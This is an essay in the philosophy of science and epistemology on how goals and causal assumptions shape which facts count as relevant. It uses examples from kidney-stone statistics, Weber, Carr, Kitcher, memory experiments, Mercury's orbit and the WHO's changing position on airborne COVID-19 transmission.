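Goals and causal assumptions can both matter even when everyone accepts the same table of figures. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of treating kidney stones. One was open surgery. Another was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which surgeons remove the stone through a small puncture in the back. They counted a treatment as a success if, three months later, the stones had gone or were smaller than 2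 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and the puncture method in 83%, so the puncture method looks better. But the picture changes if one divides the patients by the size of their stones:

| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture method |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

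Open surgery did better for small stones *and* for large stones, but worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two things disappears or reverses when one divides a population into groups. There is no mistake in the arithmetic. Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Each figure in the bottom row is an average of the two above it, but the averages give the rows very different weights:

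Open surgery: (87 × 93% + 263 × 73%) / 350 ≈ 78%

Puncture method: (270 × 87% + 80 × 69%) / 350 ≈ 83%

To remove this difference, one can calculate how often each treatment would succeed with the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, open surgery would succeed about 83% of the time and the puncture method about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the original result. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the data in the same way and also finds that open surgery has the higher success rate.

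For a patient who wants the best chance of success, the divided table isn't always a better guide than the pooled one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a case involving birth-control pills. The pill can promote thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition, through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Someone who wants to know the pill's overall effect shouldn't separate the women who became pregnant from those who didn't, because preventing pregnancy is one of the ways the pill affects the risk.

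The same could happen with the kidney figures. Suppose every number stayed the same, but the rows recorded how much the operation made patients bleed, rather than the size of their stones. "Small" would now mean little bleeding, and "large" heavy bleeding. Open surgery would do better both among patients who bled little and among those who bled heavily, but it would cause heavy bleeding far more often. A patient choosing an operation should then use the bottom row, since the bleeding is part of what the operation does. According to the encyclopedia, statistics alone can't distinguish such situations. Distinguishing them requires a causal assumption about whether the third factor influenced the treatment or resulted from it.

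In the real case the assumption is easy to defend. An operation can't change how large a stone was the day before, but the stone's size can affect both which operation the doctor chooses and how likely it is to succeed. The patient should therefore use the row for their own kind of stone. This isn't quite conclusive, because the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, such as their general health, and dividing them again might reverse the result again. We would settle that by finding out more about the patients, not by preferring one operation.

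The pooled figures are still true, but they are relevant to a different question. A clerk might pick one patient's file at random from each group and try to guess which is more likely to record a success. The clerk should choose the file from the puncture group, because the clerk only needs to know which patients did better, not why. A hospital manager might care more about cost, which Charig and colleagues put at £3,500 for open surgery and £1,861 for the puncture method. The patient, the clerk and the manager can all accept every number in the table, but different claims are material to them because they have different goals.

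### Using all the evidence

Suppose a patient with a small stone is considering open surgery. The chance of success is 78% based on all open-surgery patients, and 93% based on only those with small stones. The two figures are consistent because they are probabilities given different evidence, but the patient can use only one of them to decide.

Carnap's answer was the requirement of total evidence. When people use probabilities to decide what to believe or do, they should take into account all the relevant evidence they have. The patient knows that the stone is small, so 93% is the better guide. In *What Evidence Do You Have?*, Ram Neta (2008) states a similar requirement, that a person's confidence in a claim should be proportional to the support it gets from their total evidence. Carnap regarded the requirement as part of the method for applying inductive logic, not part of the logic itself.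 This makes sense, because the 78% figure is still true after the patient learns the size of the stone, even though it's no longer the right figure to rely on.

Without such a requirement, people could pick whichever true probability suited them, or a surgeon with a preference could pick it for them. But following it may raise further questions. The comparison so far has ignored another treatment in the same study, which broke up stones with shock waves from outside the body. It succeeded in 301 of 328 patients, or 92%, and was cheaper than either operation. This seems to bear on what the patient should do. But the percentage alone doesn't show how large those patients' stones were, and the last example is a reason to find out.

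More evidence doesn't always make people more confident. In *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, Keynes says that new relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always adds to the "weight" of the argument, meaning that the conclusion has a more substantial basis. If someone raises the probability of a claim to 90% after one test and lowers it to 70% after five more, the 70% figure is based on more evidence.

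The requirement applies only to the evidence someone has. In principle, they don't need to decide in advance which facts are relevant, because they could include everything they know and the irrelevant facts wouldn't change the result. But nobody can follow the requirement perfectly, because a person knows a huge number of things and working out what each one implies for a given claim takes time.

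Checking the facts one at a time wouldn't be enough, either. Suppose a lamp is on when two switches are in the same position and off otherwise, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Learning the position of only one switch doesn't change the probability that the lamp is on, but learning both positions establishes whether it is. A reasoner who threw out each fact that had no bearing by itself would throw out both. To avoid this, the reasoner would also have to check combinations, and thirty facts can be combined in more than a billion ways.

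People therefore have to ignore most of what they know without checking whether it is relevant. The question they want to answer and their background assumptions about what causes what help them decide where to look. A surgeon treating a kidney stone asks about its size and not about the colour of the patient's shoes, though probably no trial has ever tested whether shoe colour matters. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the surgeon's assumptions about kidneys are wrong, the surgeon may never think to ask about the fact that would correct them.

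## Must goals decide which facts matter?

Someone writing a history of the nineteenth century has no goal as definite as a surgeon's when removing a kidney stone, and could in principle write about anything that anyone did in those hundred years. The German sociologist Max Weber considered how people choose in such cases in *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis* (1904), an essay on what "objectivity" can mean in the social sciences.

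Weber thought that the facts about even one small event, such as a sale at a market, are endless, a point also made in the Lander University text. He concluded that people need a standard for choosing among them, and that they study the parts of reality connected with something they value. This connection, called value relevance, doesn't imply approval. Weber thought that prostitution, for example, was as much a subject for social science as religion or money.

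Some of Weber's contemporaries hoped to avoid relying on values to select facts by looking for laws. They held that whatever recurs regularly is essential and the rest is accidental. Weber replied that buying and selling had the same general features in the ancient world as in the modern one. Someone who wants to know how exchange came to dominate modern life is asking about a difference between the two periods, and laws that apply equally to both can't single it out. The laws help explain the difference, but people first have to decide that it needs explaining.

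Weber did not think the findings depended on values in the same way. He argued that a Chinese reader who rejected European moral ideals should still accept a correct proof in social science, because "scientific truth is precisely what is valid for all who seek the truth". People's values may affect how much a result interests them, but not whether it is correct. Weber did allow that a researcher's point of view influences the concepts they use, much as a statistician's purpose influences the choice of a basket of goods. But he thought researchers must then apply those concepts by the same rules of reasoning as everyone else.

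Reality contains endlessly many facts, so people need some standard for choosing among them. But this doesn't show that the standard has to come from their values. They might, for example, choose the events that had the largest effects.

### The death of a gingerbread seller

E. H. Carr's *What is History?* (1961) distinguishes facts about the past from historical facts, which are the ones historians use. His example is a gingerbread seller whom an angry crowd kicked to death after a petty dispute at a fair in Stalybridge in 1850. An eyewitness described the killing in some little-known memoirs, but historians ignored it for about a century, until George Kitson Clark mentioned it in a series of lectures. Carr thought this only proposed the killing as a historical fact, and that other historians still had to support it. If they accepted the interpretation Kitson Clark had used it to support,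 it might move from their footnotes into the main text, but otherwise they would forget it again.

Carr also calls it a "preposterous fallacy" to believe in a hard core of historical facts that exist independently of the historian's interpretation. This is true almost by definition if a historical fact is one that historians use, but false if it is anything that happened. The seller died in 1850 whether or not any historian heard of it. Carr doesn't seem to deny this. He insists that historians must not get the date of the Battle of Hastings wrong, and compares praising them for accuracy to praising an architect for using well-seasoned timber.

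Another of Carr's examples is the Rubicon, the small river that Julius Caesar crossed with an army in 49 BC. Millions of other people have crossed it, and Carr says historians decided for their own reasons that only Caesar's crossing was a fact of history. This makes the decision sound more arbitrary than it was, because Caesar's crossing started a civil war and most of the others changed very little.

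However, to judge which effects are large, one must first decide which effects to count. Every crossing of the Rubicon changed where countless grains of sand ended up downstream. Caesar's stands out if one counts effects on people's lives and governments. Nearly everyone cares more about those than about sand, so the standard is widely shared, but it still comes from what people care about.

Historians also depend on what earlier people thought was important. Carr wonders how anyone knows that medieval people were deeply religious, given that the chroniclers who recorded their lives were religious by profession and wrote mostly about religion. If there was evidence to the contrary, most of it is probably lost. Carr also discusses the German foreign minister Gustav Stresemann, who left 300 boxes of papers when he died in 1929. His secretary published three large volumes of selections, which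 gave a lot of space to his successes in dealing with western countries and rather little to his relations with the Soviet Union. But in 1945 the British and American governments obtained the boxes and photographed everything. A scholar who cares more about the Soviet Union can now make a different selection, which nobody can do for the Middle Ages.

### Truths nobody wants

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at *significant* truth, because truths are easy to find. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, illustrates Kitcher's point with the infinitely many truths about what is in his office and how its contents are arranged over time. A scientist could collect these for a lifetime without error and still discover nothing worth knowing. If Kitcher is right, scientists need a standard beyond truth, as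 historians do. He adds in *The Third Way* (2002) that what counts as significant depends on people's interests, which change.

Kitcher compares science to mapmaking. An underground railway map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, while a hiker's map shows the hills. Neither is a mistake, because passengers and hikers need different things. But a railway map that shows two stations in the wrong order is wrong, even if a passenger would prefer that order. So although a map's purpose determines what it has to get right, its accuracy still depends on the territory. Kitcher doubts that one ideal atlas could serve every purpose.

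He had not always thought this. In 1993 he proposed that some truths were significant regardless of anyone's interests, such as those that identify natural kinds or unify many phenomena. It is hard to make such a standard work. Magnus (2007), in *Regarding scientific significance*, considers the suggestion that a truth is significant if it helps people to discover more truths. But a truth that helps someone to catalogue trivia isn't important for that reason, so the further truths would have to be significant too, and we would still need to explain what makes them so. Counting truths doesn't help, because almost any inquiry could produce infinitely many. Looking for the most basic physical causes isn't enough either. To explain a trend in the numbers of boys and girls born, Kitcher thinks it would be useless to describe the chemistry behind each birth, while an explanation in terms of natural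 selection could be illuminating.

These failures don't rule out a standard that is independent of people's interests, but anyone who believes in one still has to say what it is.

Some questions are significant only because they may help to answer others. Magnus notes that before anyone had identified the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping to find a clue to the cause. The question lost its importance once they identified the bacterium, but any accurate figures they had collected stayed accurate. Magnus sums up Kitcher's position as relativism about significance without relativism about truth.

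If each question gets its significance from another, the chain has to end somewhere. Kitcher thinks it ends either in practical aims, such as health, or in natural curiosity, such as a child's interest in dinosaurs. Brown objects that curiosity is a weak foundation. Kitcher rejects other accounts of the aim of science by asking why achieving that aim would be so valuable, but has little to say about why satisfying curiosity would be. Brown prefers to start from the problems people run into in particular situations. But problems are problems *for* someone, so this wouldn't give science a standard independent of people either.

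Interests can keep people from the truth without making any recorded fact false. Kitcher points out that, until the 1970s, researchers who studied dominance among primates concentrated on fights between males. When more women entered the field, they noticed other kinds of events, and showed that males who seemed subordinate could have many offspring by making friends with females. The old records of fights may have been accurate, but researchers who recorded only fights were unlikely to think of the hypothesis about friendship, let alone test it.

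### Why Willie Sutton robbed banks

According to a well-known story, a priest visiting the bank robber Willie Sutton in prison asked him why he robbed banks. Sutton replied, "that's where the money is." *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) quotes the story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who used it to show that people can mean different things by the same question.

The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living. Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocers. The facts relevant to the priest's question might include Sutton's upbringing, character and religious beliefs, while those relevant to the question Sutton answered include how much cash banks hold and how well they guard it. Answers to both questions could be true, and Sutton's is funny because it is useless to the priest.

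Sutton and the priest are asking different questions rather than disagreeing about which facts are relevant to the same one. If they wrote out both questions in full, they could probably agree that the amount of cash in a bank helps to answer Sutton's and does little to answer the priest's. Their goals explain why each man asks the question he does. A listener who doesn't know those goals can't tell from the words alone which facts would count as an answer.

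### Reading as a burglar

Goals also affect which facts come to mind. In *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, Anderson and Pichert (1977) gave 39 students a 373-word story about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's house. The house is old and attractive, but it has a leaky roof and a damp basement. It also has a colour television and a rare coin collection, and nobody is home on Thursdays. The researchers told some students to read the story as a burglar and others as a home buyer.

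The story contained 72 "idea units", each a single piece of information. In earlier work, other people had rated how important each unit was to a burglar and to a homebuyer. Fifteen units mattered much more to a burglar and thirteen much more to a homebuyer. After reading the story and spending twelve minutes on a vocabulary test, the students wrote down everything they could remember. Those who had read as burglars remembered more of the burglar's units, and those who had read as homebuyers remembered more of the homebuyer's.

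A few minutes later the students tried again. Half kept the same perspective, and half switched to the other one without seeing the story again. Those who switched recalled an extra 7.1% of the information that had just become important, while those who kept their perspective recalled 2.9% less of the information that was still unimportant to them. The difference was statistically significant but not large, since each group had thirteen or fifteen units of information and 7.1% is about one unit per student.

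The students who switched also lost 7.2% of the information that had mattered to their old perspective, though this loss was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, all 16 students switched. They gained 10% of the newly important information and lost 21% of what had become unimportant, but the experiment had no comparison group that kept its perspective.

The gain is more interesting because the students had already read the story, so the new perspective couldn't have changed what they noticed while reading. It must have helped them recall, or at least report, something already in memory. One student remembered the damp basement only after imagining walking through the house and asking what was wrong with it. Of the twelve students who said clearly whether they had held anything back the first time, nine said they had written down everything they could remember, though some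 students may have left out details they thought unimportant. The losses are harder to interpret because a few students admitted leaving things out the second time.

Anderson, Pichert and Shirey (1979), in *Effects of the Reader's Schema at Different Points in Time*, tested 215 high school students and found that their perspective while reading and their perspective while recalling each affected what they recalled. In another experiment, with 71 college students, switching perspective helped them recall newly important information, and it helped about as much after two weeks as it did immediately.

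These experiments are good evidence that people's goals influence which facts they remember, but not that goals influence what is true. As with the playing cards, the researchers assumed the opposite, since they scored every answer against the same story. Nor do the experiments show that readers are stuck in their perspective. Students who had read as burglars recalled further details when they became homebuyers, so they must have stored more than a burglar needs. The students were also only playing a part for a course requirement, so the results may not apply well to people who have held a political view for thirty years.

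### When someone has fixed the question

The ratings behind the experiment varied greatly with the reader's point of view. Across two stories and three perspectives, the average correlation between ratings from different perspectives was only 0.11, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Yet the ratings of people who took a burglar's perspective helped to predict what other people remembered when they read the story as burglars. This suggests that, even if relevance depends on perspective, people with very different lives can agree fairly well about what matters to a burglar once they take up a burglar's goal.

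The reply extends the point about the tiger lawsuit from bearing to relevance as a whole. Goals determine which question someone asks, but once they have specified it completely, which facts are relevant to it no longer depends on who is asking. To specify it completely, one has to state the options, the background assumptions, and how good or bad each outcome would be. With made-up numbers, suppose that a house with a sound roof is worth £10,000 more to a buyer than its price. If the roof leaks, repairs will cost £15,000, so buying the house would leave the buyer £5,000 worse off. The buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of a leak. Buying without checking the roof has an expected value of

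0.8 × £10,000 + 0.2 × (−£5,000) = £7,000.

If the buyer finds out first, and walks away when the roof leaks, the expected value is

0.8 × £10,000 + 0.2 × £0 = £8,000.

So finding out about the roof is worth up to £1,000 to the buyer. Finding out about a damp patch that would cost £200 to fix is worth nothing for this decision, because the buyer would do the same thing either way, though it might help with haggling over the price. A burglar could do these sums for the buyer and get the same answers. For the burglar's own decision, knowing about the roof is probably worth nothing and knowing about the coin collection a great deal.

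According to this reply, nobody can work out what is relevant without a goal, but relevance can depend on a goal without being up to the person who has it. Similarly, the distance to London depends on where someone starts, but wanting it to be shorter doesn't change it.

### Two pages about hurricanes

Phillips-Brown gives a reason to doubt that people can always specify a question so completely. He discusses search engines, which are supposed to put the most relevant pages first, and argues that relevance has several dimensions:

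- *Aboutness* is whether a page is on the topic at all.
- *Salience* is whether it deals with prominent cases. Hurricane Katrina is more salient than Hurricane Hortense.
- *Similarity* is whether it covers things that resemble the topic. Tornadoes are more like hurricanes than forest fires are.
- *Informativeness* is how much it says about any of these.

Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page is detailed, and covers how hurricanes form, Hortense and forest fires. Another is brief, and covers Katrina and tornadoes. To see how the ranking depends on the weights, one can give the pages made-up scores out of ten:

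| | Aboutness | Salience | Similarity | Informativeness | Average, equal weights | Average, informativeness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed page | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5.25 | 6.0 |
| Brief page | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The brief page ranks higher if the dimensions have equal weight, and the detailed one ranks higher if informativeness counts double. Phillips-Brown argues that no weighting is privileged, so neither page is more relevant overall, and they aren't equally relevant either. Some philosophers dispute that having several dimensions leads to this kind of incomparability, and Phillips-Brown thinks it does so only sometimes. In a search for the basketball player LeBron James, for example, pages about James are better on every dimension than Phillips-Brown's professional website, so no weighting would put the website first.

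One objection is that the searcher's purpose determines the weights. If the priest and Sutton each typed the same question about robbing banks into a search engine, different pages would be most relevant to each man, and there might be a correct ranking for each. Phillips-Brown agrees that some purposes determine the weights, but he gives the example of a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of simple curiosity, with no particular aspect in mind. Her purpose is real, but it doesn't determine how much weight salience should get relative to informativeness.

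Choosing at random wouldn't remove the need for a standard. Phillips-Brown describes a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names from a hat, each candidate has a 1/6 chance, but the Republicans together have a 4/6 chance. If it tosses a coin to choose the party and then draws a name from that party, each party has a 1/2 chance, but each Democrat has a 1/4 chance and each Republican only 1/8. The newspaper can treat the candidates equally or the parties equally, but not both, and it can't determine which is better by choosing at random.

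The child typed in a topic rather than a fully specified question, and there is no claim whose probability she wants to know. Her case therefore doesn't refute the reply about fully specified questions, but it does show that the reply covers fewer cases than it might seem to. Even the homebuyer's question was fully specified only because everything in it had a value in money. A real buyer may care about the garden, the journey to work and the local school without knowing exactly how much of one they would give up for another. Facts about all three are clearly relevant to such a buyer, but there may be no answer to which is *most* relevant until the buyer decides what matters more.

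When relevance doesn't settle the order of pages, something else has to, such as the search company's profits or a wish to help small businesses. Phillips-Brown says that such values then *supplement* relevance, but that they *override* it if they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one. A search engine has to supplement relevance but can avoid overriding it. The same seems true of a teacher who has ten minutes to tell the child about hurricanes. The teacher has to choose between Katrina and the physics of storms. The child's curiosity doesn't settle that choice, but it rules out spending the time on mushrooms. If the child then becomes fascinated by how storms form, her purpose will be more definite, and the detailed page will be the better one for her.

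## What does it show that judgements of fact and relevance can be revised?

The child's new interest in storms changes which page is best for her, but not any fact about hurricanes. People sometimes lump such changes together with scientific mistakes, as if both showed that facts depend on perspective. But someone who complains that "the facts keep changing" could have any of these in mind:

- People discover that an accepted fact is false.
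- People discover that a fact they already accepted bears on a claim.
- A claim comes to matter more, or less, than it did before.

### An old fact about Mercury

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the sun. The pull of the other planets explains most but not all of this movement. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated in 1859 that about 38 arcseconds a century remained unexplained, and Simon Newcomb's improved calculations of 1882 raised the figure to about 43. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so the unexplained movement would take about three million years to complete a full circle.

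Le Verrier had solved a similar problem before. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 he worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. So it was sensible to look for another unseen planet near Mercury. People named it Vulcan, but nobody found it. Others tried changing the law of gravity instead.

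On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein announced that his new general theory of relativity added 43 arcseconds a century to the predicted movement of Mercury's perihelion. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) gives the gap between the earlier prediction and observation as 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Astronomers had known about this gap for half a century, and it now became evidence for a theory that none of them could have had in mind.

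If anything, this change seems to support the neutrality of the figure, because Le Verrier could hardly have slanted his calculations towards a theory that was 56 years away. But it counts against the idea that anyone can draw up a final list of relevant facts. A physicist in 1880 who listed the evidence for and against every known theory of gravity could not have included this use of Mercury.

Einstein also changed his mind about what Mercury showed. In 1913 he and Michele Besso had calculated that an earlier version of the theory explained only 18 arcseconds. He kept quiet about this and went on working on that version for two years, but in November 1915 he gave the same 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons for abandoning it. Janssen and Renn think his earlier patience was perfectly rational, because the shortfall was disappointing but not disastrous. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the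 problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, points out that the main rival at the time, Gunnar Nordström's theory, didn't get Mercury right either. The shortfall therefore gave Einstein little reason to prefer Nordström's theory, but a good reason to prefer one that explained the full 43 arcseconds.

### How can old evidence support a new theory?

Mercury makes trouble for the definition of bearing as a change in probability. Let H be general relativity and E the report of Mercury's excess movement. By 1915 physicists were practically certain of E, so it was already among their background assumptions K, and P(E | K) was 1. But then

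P(H | E and K) = P(H and E | K) / P(E | K) = P(H | K) / 1 = P(H | K).

By the definition, E had no bearing on general relativity, although physicists regarded it as some of the best evidence they had for the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in *Theory and Evidence* (1980).

Daniel Garber suggested that physicists did learn something new in 1915. They already knew the figure, but not that general relativity implied it. This explains why Einstein's confidence should have risen that November, but not so easily why the figure still supports the theory for a student who has known about both for years. Howson argues that no solution of this type can work, and that ordinary probability theory already contains a simpler one.

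A natural solution to the problem is to leave E out of K and ask how likely E would be if the theory were true, and how likely if it were false. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) uses the example of a lottery that John has won. We know that John won, but in a fair lottery with a million tickets, his ticket still had only a one-in-a-million chance. Similarly, knowing that Mercury's orbit has an excess movement of 43 arcseconds doesn't make that movement certain under every theory of gravity.

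Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a physicist who ignores Mercury gives general relativity a probability of 0.1. If the theory is true, astronomers would very probably find an excess of about 43 arcseconds, so give E a probability of 0.9. If it is false, the excess might have been almost anything, including zero, so give E a probability of 0.05. Then

P(H | E and K) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

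General relativity has no number that Einstein could have tuned to get 43 for Mercury. If he had adjusted the theory until it gave the right answer, this calculation would be misleading, since a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit anything.

Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, thinks that Glymour made an elementary error. That may be too quick, because it isn't always clear what leaving out E involves. Astronomers' tables of Mercury's positions also contain the excess, so one would have to leave out parts of those too, and nobody knows exactly how confident physicists would have been in 1915 if they hadn't known about the excess. Still, E raises confidence in the theory as long as E is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false.

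The definition of bearing therefore needs a small change so that K does not already contain the fact whose bearing is in question. Under the changed definition, Mercury's orbit already bore on general relativity before Einstein's calculation showed him that it did.

### A fact check that was wrong

The World Health Organization (WHO) once presented as fact a claim that turned out to be false. WHO (2020) posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter on 28 March, with a picture headed "FACT CHECK". WHO said the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to keep a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

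WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief dated the next day, argued against airborne spread mainly because an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported any. It also cited hospitals that had found no genetic material from the virus in the air around patients. WHO gave much less weight to evidence on the other side. In a laboratory experiment, the virus had survived in fine airborne particles for up to three hours, but WHO objected that a powerful machine had produced the particles, not a coughing patient. Other researchers had looked for viral genetic material in air samples, and WHO replied that such material doesn't prove that the air contains infectious virus.

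These objections were reasonable, but the absence of reports from China deserved similar scrutiny. It is strong evidence only if investigators would probably have noticed and reported airborne infections. If they assumed that anyone infected at close range had caught the virus from droplets, they would have reported few airborne cases however many there were, much as astronomers would have seen no parallax whether or not the Earth moved if the stars were far enough away. The brief was also more cautious than the post. It allowed for airborne spread during certain medical procedures, called for more studies, and mentioned that the American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

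WHO changed its position slowly. In July 2020 more than 230 scientists urged it to take airborne spread seriously. According to the Los Angeles Times' *World Health Organization acknowledges that coronavirus can linger in the air* (2020), WHO replied that nobody had definitively demonstrated such spread, but that it was possible in outbreaks like one at a choir practice, after which 53 of 61 singers fell ill. That October, WHO acknowledged that fine particles could transmit the virus, but only in settings such as crowded, badly ventilated rooms (Advisory Board, 2022). According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022), WHO called such particles important in April 2021 but avoided the word "airborne", and in December 2021 a page on its website described airborne transmission as important at both short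 and long range.

The vocabulary changed too. The 2020 brief separated droplets, larger than 5 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, from smaller particles that could float for more than a metre. *How did we get here* criticises this boundary for not matching how exhaled particles travel. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) replaced both terms with "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes. "Airborne transmission" now means breathing them in at any distance, and "direct deposition" means having them land on the mouth, nose or eyes. Breathing in the virus from a friend across a small table is airborne transmission in the 2024 terminology, but in 2020 WHO would probably have attributed it to droplets.

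The post seems to have been false even in the old sense of "airborne", since WHO later accepted that the virus also spreads over long distances. So it seems that more changed than the meaning of the word.

"COVID-19 is not airborne" was accepted as a fact but never was one, and many scientists did not accept it even then. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, suggest that the droplet theory was also convenient, because it supported simple advice about washing hands and keeping a distance, and made a worldwide shortage of protective equipment seem less urgent. Greenhalgh and Jimenez had both argued for airborne transmission, so their account of their opponents' motives warrants some caution. But if they are right, contextual values helped to determine what WHO accepted, though not how the virus spread.

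### When it starts to matter whether a window opens

How the virus spread also affected which other claims were relevant. If it spread only through droplets and contaminated surfaces, whether a classroom's windows opened mattered for comfort and heating bills but hardly at all for infection. If it spread through the air, whether they opened could matter a great deal for infection too. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that teachers in one part of British Columbia opened their classroom windows to let in fresh air, and school officials had the windows screwed shut.

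The teachers and officials could agree about which windows opened and still disagree about whether it mattered. If the officials dismissed it because they thought the virus wasn't airborne, they made a factual mistake that better evidence could correct. If they understood the risk but cared more about the heating bill, better evidence about the virus might not change their minds, because they would be weighing money against health. So people can revise their judgement of what is relevant because they have corrected a factual mistake or because their goals have changed. Only a change in goals shows that relevance depends on perspective, and even then the facts about which windows opened don't depend on anyone's priorities.

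### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new evidence can take away someone's reason for a belief. *Rebutting* evidence is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. *Undercutting* evidence is a reason to think that the original evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true. In a standard example of undercutting, someone sees a wall that looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The wall may well be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

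The history of airborne disease includes an example of each. Many doctors once believed that tuberculosis spread only through droplets. Around 1960 William Wells, Robert Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month caught the disease. The researchers gave a comparison group air from the same ward that they had first treated with germ-killing ultraviolet light, and none of those animals caught it. The experiment rebutted the doctors' belief by showing that tuberculosis could travel through the air.

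Alexander Langmuir, who later ran the epidemiology branch of what became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worked on a study of crowding in military barracks. When the army spaced soldiers further apart, fewer fell ill. Langmuir's team took this as support for the view that droplets spread the illness, because they expected distance to make no difference to an airborne disease. But a sick person's breath is most concentrated near them and thins out as it mixes with the room's air, so spacing people out should reduce airborne infection too. Jimenez and colleagues argue that the same mistake misled researchers for a century. Pointing out the mistake undercuts Langmuir's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the soldiers caught their illnesses from the air.

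Undercutting evidence changes what we take a fact to support, while rebutting evidence can show that an accepted fact is false. Nobody has had to withdraw the finding that the soldiers who slept further apart fell ill less often.

### Why no report is beyond revision

Someone might argue that conclusions like "COVID-19 is not airborne" are open to revision, but bare reports like "this air sample contained no trace of the virus" are not. In the early 1930s, a group of philosophers in Vienna argued about whether science could rest on "protocol sentences", simple records of what an observer perceived at a certain time and place. Some hoped that these would need no further support.

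Otto Neurath, one of the group, disagreed. He thought that if a protocol sentence conflicted with other sentences scientists accept, they might reasonably reject it, since the observer may have been careless, dreaming or lying. He compared scientists to sailors who can never take their ship into dry dock and start again, but have to rebuild it at sea, where they can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on.

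Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), objected that Neurath had given no rules for rejecting protocols, which would let scientists save any theory by striking out the reports they disliked. Popper thought scientists test theories against "basic statements", which describe observable events at particular places and times, and accept these statements by decision. Seeing a needle move may cause a physicist to accept "the needle moved", but it can't prove the statement. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which people reach by following rules and can challenge if something went wrong. Anyone who doubts a basic statement can test it further, for example by checking the needle with another instrument. Scientists stop testing when they are satisfied for the time being, without having reached certainty.

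W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that experience tests people's beliefs together, as a web, so a failed prediction shows that some belief is wrong but not which one. People can keep any belief if they change enough others, and could even dismiss an awkward observation as a hallucination. He also argued that no belief, not even a law of logic, is immune to revision. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and correctly proposed an undiscovered planet. They tried the same solution when Mercury strayed, but were wrong. They could not have worked out in advance, by logic alone, which belief to give up.

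However, Quine didn't think every revision was equally good. He expected people to prefer simple systems and to avoid disturbing more beliefs than necessary. These are epistemic values, and people may disagree about how to weigh them. But someone who had kept believing in Vulcan would have had to keep explaining why nobody could see it.

### Does "revisable" mean "perspectival"?

A thermometer reading is open to revision because the thermometer may be broken, which has nothing to do with the goals of the person reading it. So the fact that people can always revise what they accept doesn't show that what they accept depends on their perspective, or that there are no neutral facts.

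In his 1913 manuscript with Besso, Einstein at first calculated that the sun would move Mercury's perihelion by 1,821 arcseconds a century, and wrote next to this absurd result that he had checked it independently. They had used a figure for the sun's mass that was ten times too large, and since the formula squares the mass, the answer was a hundred times too large. It is hard to see what goal this error could have served. Elsewhere in the manuscript, Einstein made several mistakes when checking whether the theory treated rotation as he hoped, and Weinstein notes that they gave him the answer he wanted. Here his hopes may well have made him less careful. In both cases, the remedy was to redo the calculations.

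Defenders of neutral facts can point out that a view can be corrected only if there is something to be right about. If there were no fact about how COVID-19 spreads, WHO would have changed its message between 2020 and 2021 without correcting it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a history of error that there are no facts. But it doesn't show that today's view is right, or that every revision is an improvement. On 11 February 2020, for example, WHO's Director-General said that the virus was airborne, then withdrew the word during the same press conference, replacing a true statement with a false one.

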